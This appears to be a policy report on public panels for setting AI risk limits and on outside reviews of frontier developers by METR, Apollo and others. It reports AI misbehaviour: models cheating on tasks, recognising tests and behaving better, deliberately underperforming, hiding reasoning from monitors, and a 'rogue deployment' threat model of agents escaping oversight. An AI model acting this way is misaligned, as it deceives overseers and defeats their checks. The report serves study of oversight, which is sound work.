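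The sixth round was about AI agents, and its results informed the Stanford forum. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten respondents wanted an agent to ask permission in high-stakes situations, even if that made it slower. Nearly half wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps.

A regulator would want to know the exact question and sample before using some of CIP's figures. Its annual review reports that 58% of participants thought AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives. The Index gives 58% as the share who trust chatbots more than elected representatives, which is a different claim. The summary of the sixth round gives 38% for the question about decisions, in a passage on North America.

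CIP also turns public concerns into tests for AI models, which may be its most useful contribution to risk management. For example, it worked with mental health professionals and the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, on a test that covers suicide, child safety and symptoms of psychosis. Such tests make it harder for a developer to leave out a harm on the grounds that nobody can measure it. CIP says its evaluations influenced safety decisions and release planning in 2025, but it does not name a model that a developer delayed or changed because of them.

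The table compares what these exercises asked and what they could change.

| Exercise | What participants considered | Did it decide a risk class or tolerance? | Who could act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Duties of developers | Risk classes, but not tolerance | The Commission, and developers that sign |
| Engaged California | Priorities for AI policy | Neither | State government, with no duty to adopt anything |
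| Snohomish County assembly | A county's own use of AI | Neither | The county |
| Stanford forum, 2025 | Guardrails and controls for agents | Neither; product behaviour only | Six companies, voluntarily |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Principles for a chatbot | Neither; model behaviour only | Anthropic, which trained an experimental model |
| CIP's risk exercise, 2023 | Which AI risks matter most | It ranked concerns but added no class | OpenAI, which agreed only to consider them |
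| Global Dialogues | Use, trust and expectations | Neither; mostly model behaviour | Any company or government, voluntarily |

### Expert panels and outside seats

Experts can work faster than a public panel and need less preparation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on a one-day roundtable in Berkeley and an online workshop, where participants from universities, industry, civil society and government gave feedback but did not necessarily endorse the recommendations. Such a group is well placed to judge whether a threshold is measurable, but it has no special right to decide how many deaths are acceptable, and different experts might give a different answer.

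Two companies have given outsiders a formal role in their governance. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, with trustees who hold no shares in the company. It gave the trustees power to elect a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority, and to choose their own successors. Except in the marginal-risk cases that need the Trust's approval, the Trust's power over a release is indirect. Executives make the decision, and the trustees help choose the directors who oversee them.

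OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the more direct power to hold back a model until the company deals with a safety problem. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment that the committee would remain part of the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, joined the nonprofit's board but not the for-profit's board.

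Both bodies can resist commercial pressure in ways that an ordinary board might not, but neither lets the public take part. Users, workers and people at risk from a catastrophe do not elect the members of either body and have no reserved seats. Landemore and Tang report that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have urged Washington to support an international slowdown. These employees know the technology well, but they had to make their case by petition.

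### Can ordinary people do this well?

Members of a public panel can judge how much risk is acceptable if experts explain the risk estimates and their uncertainty, because this is a value judgment. A panel would probably do badly at judging whether a model would help someone make a virus, since most people cannot tell. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, notes that experts have historically governed new technologies with little public input, and argues that AI's reach into healthcare, employment and justice calls for more inclusion.

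A harder problem is that panel members depend on others for information. Some evidence about weapons has to stay secret, so a panel must trust whoever summarises it. The people who write the briefing can also influence members. At the Stanford forum, academics and civil society groups vetted the material for balance and accuracy. Such vetting protects against a one-sided answer, but the question put to members could still be one-sided.

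Meta lists two guiding questions for that forum: how people should use AI agents and where users find them most valuable. Both assume that people will use agents. Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* described the agenda as questions the industry was considering. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* announced a July 2026 symposium on what drives people to adopt AI and what stands in their way. The programme also included perceived risks, so the lab did not exclude critics. But a company that pays for advice about its products is usually more likely to ask how to improve them than whether to delay them.

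The Collective Intelligence Project faces a milder version of the same pressure. Its *Global Dialogues* invites partners, including AI companies, to submit questions, and the partners in 2025 included Anthropic and OpenAI. One advantage is that companies are more likely to use answers to questions they asked. The safest arrangement is probably to let both developers and affected groups propose questions, in line with the 1996 committee's advice to involve people early.

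Organised interests can also capture a process by turning up more often than everyone else. A large developer can send lawyers and engineers to every meeting of a year-long drafting exercise, while a patients' group may have one person who can attend some of them. Companies cannot apply for a seat on a randomly selected panel, but they can still lobby the people who choose the experts and write the briefing. Paying smaller groups to attend, as the committee recommended, would narrow the gap in both kinds of process.

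Panels may also be too slow. Anthropic released new models on 1 September and 9 November 2026, and a good panel may take longer than the roughly ten weeks between them. This rules out convening a panel for every release, but a limit on deaths or damage does not change with each model, so one panel could set a limit for several years and reviewers could check each new model against it. The 1996 committee also argued that deliberation can save as much time as it takes, since excluding people may cause longer delays later. That argument is less persuasive for AI, because a developer can release a model even if the excluded people object.

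It is also unclear which public should decide. A pandemic or a large cyberattack could harm people anywhere, but the Stanford forum covered two countries. Global Dialogues covers around 70, but averages only about 14 people per country in each round. Opinions about who should be in charge also differ between regions. In the sixth round, people in Asia tended to trust AI companies more and government less, while Europeans tended to do the opposite. Parallel national panels could show whether people in different countries would accept similar limits. If they would not, applying the strictest limit everywhere would protect everyone, but people in countries that would accept looser limits might lose benefits they would have preferred to keep.

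### Consultation without power

A company or government can gather excellent advice and still do what it had already planned. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* describes many early participation exercises as "nice to have" and easily separated from the main decisions. *Experimental Publics*, an essay on public input into generative AI, notes the imbalance between ordinary citizens and companies that can spend billions of dollars on a model, even though many of these companies cautiously invite feedback. Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who warn of "pluralism washing", in which technical methods for reflecting many people's values leave biases and power differences unchanged.

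In the 2023 risk exercise, participants gave specific advice and OpenAI considered it, but the public could not find out why the company did or did not follow each point. Such an exercise can make things worse if the company later cites it as evidence of public support. It still has some value because it left a record that critics can now compare with the company's framework.

There are good reasons to limit the power of a panel chosen by lot, but they don't justify giving it none. Developers can reasonably object that they cannot promise to carry out recommendations before seeing them, since some may be illegal, technically impossible or dangerous. The panel is also not accountable to voters, so it is not clear that its decision should override that of an elected government. The organiser can restrict the panel to lawful and feasible options, and promise in advance either to adopt its choice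 or to publish specific reasons for rejecting it. A government could make that promise a legal duty, much as US law already requires agencies to respond to significant comments on a proposed rule.

A simple test of any consultation is whether the organiser could name, before it begins, a decision that it might change. Snohomish County could, but an AI company that asks what people value in its products often could not, or could name only a change to the product's settings.

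### An illustration: one panel for one limit

This design is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a national regulator has legal power to limit the risk of catastrophic cyberattacks involving AI and must set the limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example that limits how many percentage points AI may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. The regulator adapts this example, setting the damage at $100 billion and measuring the increase against a fixed baseline of the tools available in 2021. The limit covers all developers together, so that no single developer can claim the whole allowance. The panel has to choose the number of percentage points per year.

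Before recruiting the panel, the regulator publishes the question members will consider and commits to adopt the panel's limit within 60 days or explain to the legislature why it will not. It pays for the panel from public funds. The panel may also report that the question is a bad one.

A steering group made up of a developer, an independent security researcher, a hospital manager, a small business owner and a consumer advocate oversees the preparation of the panel's evidence briefing. Members can add facts or objections but can't delete each other's. The hospital manager points out that an attack may kill patients long before it costs $100 billion, so analysts add estimates of deaths. Specialists with security clearance read the secret evidence and tell the panel whether it would change any of the figures.

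**Choosing the members.** The regulator writes to 20,000 randomly selected addresses, and 1,000 people volunteer. From these it draws 100 by lot so that the panel matches the population in age, sex, region, education and attitude to AI. It matches on attitude because people who already love or fear AI are more likely to volunteer. Members receive pay, childcare and an interpreter if they need one. A random panel of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 2% of the population, compared with 55% for a panel of 40.

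**Learning and questioning.** The panel meets over four weekends. Analysts present three options, treating each attack as costing exactly $100 billion.

| Added chance of an attack per year | Expected damage per year | Cost of extra safeguards per year | Harmless security requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $1 billion | None | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | $100 million | $150 million | 1 in 200 |
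| 0.01 percentage points | $10 million | $700 million | 1 in 20 |

Moving from the loosest limit to the middle one prevents $900 million of expected damage and costs $150 million. Moving from the middle limit to the strictest prevents another $90 million but costs another $550 million. A member who cares only about the total cost will choose the middle option. A member who thinks society should pay extra to avoid a catastrophe may choose the strictest. A security researcher may object that blocking one request in 20 would leave hospitals less protected. Half the members first see the risk described as a yearly chance of disaster, while the other half see it described as average damage per year. The two groups then swap so the wording does not determine the result.

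After the second weekend, members send the analysts questions, such as how far off the estimates could be, or whether developers could give verified security researchers a version with fewer blocks. The analysts have a month to reply. If the version for researchers would work, it becomes a fourth option. In this example, it would not, because attackers could too easily pose as researchers.

**Voting.** In a secret ballot, each member writes down the highest added risk they would accept. Suppose 22 choose 1 percentage point, 47 choose 0.1 and 31 choose 0.01. The panel adopts the median, 0.1. If members prefer limits closer to their own choice, this limit would beat the loosest by 78 votes to 22 and the strictest by 69 to 31. The panel publishes the full count and the minority's reasons.

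To check the result, a second panel of 100 people works at the same time with different facilitators and never meets the first. If it also chooses 0.1, the regulator can be more confident that the answer does not depend on a few persuasive members. If it chooses 0.01, the regulator should publish both results and ask the legislature to decide between them. A survey of 1,000 people who did not take part shows how far deliberation changed opinions.

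Suppose both panels choose a limit of 0.1 percentage points. The regulator adopts it for three years and divides the allowance among developers. Technical staff work out which capabilities and safeguards would keep each company within its share, and outside reviewers test whether the company has stayed within it. If a developer argues that the limit is too costly, it can present new evidence to the next panel. If the regulator decides to allow one percentage point instead, it has to tell the legislature why it accepts ten times the risk that the panels chose, and panel members can testify in reply.

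## What outside reviewers examine and what access they get

Someone has to examine what a developer does to tell whether it has stayed within a risk limit, or even followed its own framework. How much an outside reviewer can conclude depends on what they examine, which may be one finished model or the whole company, and on what the company lets them see.

### From one model to a whole company

Testing a finished model requires the least from the developer. The evaluator gets access to the model, picks tasks that bear on a particular danger, gives the model suitable tools and several attempts at each task, and compares its scores with those of earlier models or human experts. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting AI systems that covertly pursue their own goals, lists an example from July 2026 in *Scheming research*. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage,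 and compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its development.

The evaluator produces scores and a written judgment, which the developer often summarises in its system card. Success at a task shows that the model can do it under the test conditions, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, since a better prompt or tool might have produced a success. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, planning for laboratory experiments, and hacking, and let the testers use their own methods. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. Finding a problem in an early checkpoint leaves more time to fix it.

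A reviewer of a risk report examines its argument and needs to see the evidence behind it. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company provided internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. METR also drew on its own earlier tests of Claude models. METR (2026) received the unredacted text of a later report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. It then published a summary of the company's case and the redactions, with an assessment of how well the report presented its evidence.

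This kind of reviewer can judge whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. A negative finding would mean the company had not shown its models to be safe, but it would not show that they are dangerous.

Compliance reviewers check whether the company kept the commitments in its framework. For each commitment, they decide what record would prove that staff kept it, ask for that record, and interview people where the records are incomplete. If the framework requires a test before staff use a new model, for example, they compare the date of the test with the date of first use. They list the lapses they find, and their findings can support the claim that the company followed its own procedures in the cases they checked.

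An adequacy reviewer needs the same evidence, plus a standard for acceptable risk. The reviewer estimates the risk that remains after mitigation, compares it with the standard, and reports any gap. In the earlier example, a developer tolerated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a biological attack per year, but its safeguards left a chance of 1 in 2,000. If its framework promised only to test the safeguards before release, and the developer did so, it would pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review, because the remaining risk is five times the level it tolerated. Real frameworks state no such tolerance, so an adequacy reviewer today would have to take a standard from elsewhere.

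The most ambitious kind of review is an audit of the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's digital systems, computing hardware and governance together. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which a careful test of one part leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. Auditors would verify the company's claims, then compare its practices with its own policies, with regulations and with industry best practice. The company could correct factual errors before the auditors reported their conclusions, reasoning and recommendations.

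Such an audit can support claims about how a company manages risk in general, including risk from models it never releases. It would also cover more kinds of harm than most safety frameworks do. One of the paper's four risk categories is "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI. This category could include the case of a chatbot that makes a small share of its users ill.

### What each kind of access adds

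*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, calls access "black-box" if an evaluator can only send queries and read the outputs. With "white-box" access, the evaluator can also see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), design, training data and development documents. There are several levels of access in between, and each helps a reviewer avoid a different mistake.

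A reviewer might want to know whether a model could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. If the model refuses to help through the public interface, the reviewer learns how the product behaves but not whether the model has the knowledge, which an attacker might be able to extract with a jailbreak.

A reviewer who tests a version without safeguards won't mistake a refusal for ignorance. But if that version gets most of the questions wrong, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have recognised the test and answered badly on purpose. Its reasoning traces, the text it writes while working through a problem, can help the reviewer tell which. If the model wrote out the right procedure there and then gave a different one as its answer, the low score is misleading. Companies often show users only a summary of the traces, so reviewers ask for the raw text.

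A model's written reasoning can also omit something that affected its answer. Researchers with access to the model's internals can look for signs of hidden knowledge in the calculations behind an answer. They can also briefly retrain a copy to see whether it shows an ability that seemed to be missing. These methods are still developing, and they require researchers to handle some of the developer's most valuable property.

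Even a perfect test of a model doesn't show how the company uses it. Internal documents let reviewers check whether customers will get the same version, whether the company's own biologists got a higher score, and whether staff were using the model before anyone tested it. Employees can explain what nobody wrote down. But if the company picks the documents and the employees, reviewers may still get a selective picture. Reviewers who can search the company's systems themselves may notice tests or uses of the model that nobody mentioned.

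Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this deeper access. Outsiders have often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release, and the danger depends partly on whether the company's monitors cover every use. OpenAI's monitoring did not cover the tests that led to the break-in, and an evaluator could have examined the finished model for months without finding that out.

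### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

| Level | What separates it from the others | What Brundage and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and speak mainly about a particular system | A starting point for all frontier AI; equal to the best current practice as of January 2026 |
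| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and assess more of its overall risk | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still fewer assumptions on trust, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Research and early trials, because it is not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Research first, then trials; also not yet feasible |

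The levels describe how deep an audit goes, not how safe the company is. A reckless developer could receive a terrible report from an AAL-4 audit, and a careful one might have had only an AAL-1 audit.

A hypothetical example shows what the extra access can change. A developer claims that its monitoring software catches at least 95% of its models' attempts to get around their controls. For an AAL-1 audit, the developer gives the auditors the software and a model to test it on. The auditors stage 1,000 attempts, and the software catches 970, or 97%. The sampling error is about one percentage point either way, so they report that the software met the claim in their tests.

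For an AAL-2 audit, the company also hands over its records of where its models run and lets the auditors interview its engineers. The auditors find that the software monitors only 80% of internal use. If attempts are equally common everywhere, it catches 0.80 × 0.97, or about 78% of them. The engineers add that one alert in ten arrives when nobody is on duty, so staff learn of only about 70% of attempts in time. The true figure could be lower if the unmonitored 20% includes hacking tests, where attempts may be more common.

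The AAL-1 auditors were right about the software, but anyone who took their finding as a description of the whole company would have been badly misled. The AAL-2 auditors could be misled too, because they relied on the company's records of where its models run and might not notice if someone had left out a set of computers.

Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. In the invented case, the 97% finding would lapse if the company changed the model or the monitoring software. Auditors would periodically repeat their deep assessments of matters that change slowly, such as governance, do extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and monitor the fastest-changing systems continuously.

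### Access at the main developers

Anthropic has promised the broadest access. In September, its chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

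On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their first assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed within three weeks. Anthropic also works with Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

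Nobody has settled what "employee-like" access means. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what information embedded evaluators should have. An ordinary employee may know little about other teams' work, so "employee-like" access could be wide or narrow depending on which employee the company has in mind.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access in September. The resulting pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations, each with its own task.

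| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | At first, selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers. A team of six has four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its results | Checkpoints from that run, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring records |
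| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning; selected tests; many transcripts. Staff have six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, for findings meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that this access "is not comparable to" an employee's. Transluce's staff can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether they may, and it must also approve the people Transluce sends. Both organizations plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. Goodfire's part looked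 to him a lot like contract work.

The two companies' approaches differ mainly in who decides what a reviewer examines. A reviewer assigned a selected set of alignment tests might have had no reason to ask about the warning signs or the monitoring gap that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. A reviewer who could move around the company like an employee would have had a better chance of connecting them, although OpenAI's own employees failed to do so.

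Narrower access still has its uses. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, which is more freedom than a company gives when it asks an outsider to repeat a particular test. Apollo will examine four stated claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
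- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work. Readers should therefore be able to tell which of the four claims Apollo could test properly.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the clearest account of the access Google and Meta gave outside reviewers. Both companies took part, along with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast the AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four.

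METR learned more about the companies from this exercise than it would have from testing their released models. METR also designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company has a new model to release. But outsiders have less chance of finding something unexpected when a company supplies information for a report than when it lets them work inside the company for months.

### Government institutes

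Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models across several areas of security between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release and made voluntary testing agreements with frontier developers. In 2025, the US government refocused the centre on national security, and its duties now include looking for security weaknesses and hidden malicious behaviour in AI systems from rival countries.

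Government testers can have an advantage in judging nuclear and other weapons risks because some of the necessary knowledge is secret. A centre with a national security mandate is less suited to studying whether a chatbot makes people dependent on it. Government testers also may not get deep access, since a developer that volunteers for testing can still negotiate what they see.

Governments and private evaluators also share expertise. METR works with the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

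### Protecting what reviewers see

Developers have reason to worry about giving outsiders access to their models. Hurel and colleagues, who drew on three workshops and consulted 39 experts, identify seven security risks, any of which could help someone turn a model into a weapon. An intruder might use an evaluator's access to steal the model, or collect enough of its answers to reconstruct its abilities. Someone might tamper with the model, or find a way past its safeguards that others could use. Evaluators might accidentally expose confidential material or have their passwords stolen, and their accounts might keep working after the evaluation ends.

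METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key in March 2026 that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes neither incident gave anyone access to sensitive information. It treated both as near-misses and spent more on security.

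METR already had rules to limit the damage from a leak. In February, METR (2026) explained that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

The RUSI report offers developers a way to match their precautions to the access they give. For each of six types of access, from sending queries to using the company's computing infrastructure, it rates the severity of each security risk. It then assigns technical, procedural and contractual measures to the developer, the evaluator or both. A developer should give evaluators only the access and data they need, for only as long as they need them, and plan on the assumption that an attacker will get in.

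These rules could defeat the purpose of a deep review if applied strictly. In the invented monitoring example, the AAL-1 auditors needed only the software and a model for their task, so they never saw the gap in coverage.

One way to protect secrets is to give a few reviewers broad access but prevent them from taking anything away. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, at the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Where even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise the material for the auditors. This would protect secrets better, but the auditors would have to check that the summary had not left out the problem they were looking for. OpenAI will give Transluce's staff devices to use on site, which should make it harder to take data out of the building.

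Hurel and colleagues also ask the industry to agree on common names and tiers for access, to share standards for providing it securely, and to revise both as attackers change their methods. Common tiers would make it easier to compare promises such as Altman's with what a company delivers. The paper covers private evaluators and closed models, not government regulators or models that anyone can download. Google supported the project.

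### The cost of a deep review

Outside reviewers need money and rare skills. METR (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in independent evaluation over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year per company, about forty times METR's estimate for one line of work.

More money will not immediately produce more people who can find a flaw in a training run. METR is reviewing Anthropic and OpenAI, and has worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If its methods miss a problem, that problem could go unnoticed at several companies. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different levels and specialities,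 which could help companies and governments tell skilled new auditors from unskilled ones.

Reviews also take up the time of the developer's staff. If four groups of reviewers each held two-hour interviews with 20 employees, the interviews would take 160 hours of staff time, or about four weeks of one person's work. That is a small amount for a large company, but many of the questions would go to the few people who understand its monitoring and its latest training run, and those same people would also have to fix whatever the reviewers found.

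Reviewers with better access can still struggle to interpret the evidence. In its October assessment at Anthropic, METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about what to make of it.

### When a model recognises the test

Some models can tell that they are in a test, and may behave better as a result. To see how much this matters, imagine a model that would sabotage 1 in every 100 real tasks of a certain kind. If it behaved the same way in tests, an evaluator who ran 200 of them would have an 87% chance of seeing sabotage at least once:

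1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Now suppose that it recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. The chance of sabotage in any one test falls to 1 in 1,000, and the evaluator's chance of seeing it falls to 18%:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

Running 2,000 tests would bring the chance back to about 87%. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would be enough.

Some deeper kinds of access can help when models recognise tests. Reasoning traces may show that a model suspects a test, and researchers can look for signs of this suspicion in its internals. Checkpoints from earlier in training let evaluators see whether the model behaved worse before it learned to recognise tests. Reviewers can also look for misconduct in records of the model's ordinary work, as Apollo plans to do at OpenAI. A model that knows it is being watched may still hide what it does, but reviewers do not have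 to build a test realistic enough to fool it. They do need the company's permission to see those records, which may contain trade secrets and customers' data.

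## What outside reviews have found

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed five of Anthropic's written arguments about the risks its models pose, and agreed each time that the risk was low. METR also assessed four companies together, tested an OpenAI model and helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Much of the detailed public record of outside review therefore comes from METR, and a large part of it concerns Anthropic.

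### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic wrote its first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for duties its framework might later impose. It assessed whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in public use, might commit sabotage that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic thought this very unlikely because the models often failed at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide their reasoning during such tasks, and probably had no dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

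In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR split the report's case into its main claims. For each claim, the reviewers judged the reasoning and the information supplied, then decided whether they agreed. They graded their objections as minor, significant or critical, and found no critical flaws, defined as those likely to change the main conclusion.

The reviewers also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions their analysis depended on, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. Anthropic had to confirm or deny each one. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It completed only one interview before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistency.

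The checklist led to the most important correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on what the model wrote while reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and monitors that read its reasoning would then miss them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published information on the problem in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5.

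METR still had doubts about the final version. A model might learn to hide a bad goal, or to recognise a test, without reasoning about it in words, which would make Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour weaker evidence than the company claimed. METR considered this unlikely in a model with such limited abilities and agreed that the risk was low.

An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor. Anthropic resolved some issues by revising its report and others by providing explanations. The process took about ten weeks.

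### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) addressed the same question about Claude Opus 4.6, using the same method. Anthropic let the reviewers read five passages that it withheld from the public, and answered more than two dozen of their questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It was uncertain about one of the four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

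Part of METR's doubt came from Opus 4.6's conduct. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in 5. The two measurements used different equipment and checks, so the comparison is rough. Anthropic's own assessment had also missed some mild misbehaviour, and METR suspected that more had gone undetected.

Anthropic's private answers eased some of the reviewers' concerns and raised others. The company explained why the new model refused less often to help with safety research, and METR withdrew an objection. Anthropic also disclosed that its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at sabotage than the company had reported. The disclosure made the model slightly less worrying, but made METR somewhat more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's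 other experiments.

Anthropic revised its report within three weeks of sharing the first draft, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. One of the significant issues concerned Anthropic's argument that misalignment would come mainly from reinforcement learning. METR had pointed out that misalignment could also arise in other stages of training.

The next review was much more critical. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report included a section on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research in AI or other fields and so contribute to a catastrophe. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined how that survey worked.

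The crucial question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people surveyed had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. Staff also read at the start of the survey that it would help rule the threshold in or out, and METR thought this and other wording might nudge them towards low answers. METR already doubted that people accurately judge AI's effect on their work, based on its own experiments with software developers.

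Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In its March review, METR accepted that all five had changed their answers. Anthropic later disclosed in correspondence that one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR pointed out in April that the company had counted this missing answer as a "no".

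METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. It argued that progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

METR found that a section of Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests suggested the same and because the model had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Based on Anthropic's original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

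METR expected the company to correct the survey count, so it also wrote a version of its review that accounted for the correction. In that version, METR removed one significant issue and one minor issue. The survey was still not a good test even with an accurate count, and METR kept its overall verdict.

### The August 2026 report

By August, Anthropic had raised its own estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supported the new rating with eight main claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

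Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises them as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. Anthropic's comments on the draft led to small improvements but did not change any conclusion.

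By then, some of METR's earlier criticism also appeared in Anthropic's own report. Anthropic listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed, as METR had argued in 2025. Anthropic may have reached this view independently, since its researchers also study the problem.

Anthropic is not known to have changed anything in response to the October review. A separate METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November. It again found the risk low, but METR considered it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold.

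### Testing models directly

In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It examined whether agents had the means and motive to do so, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity.

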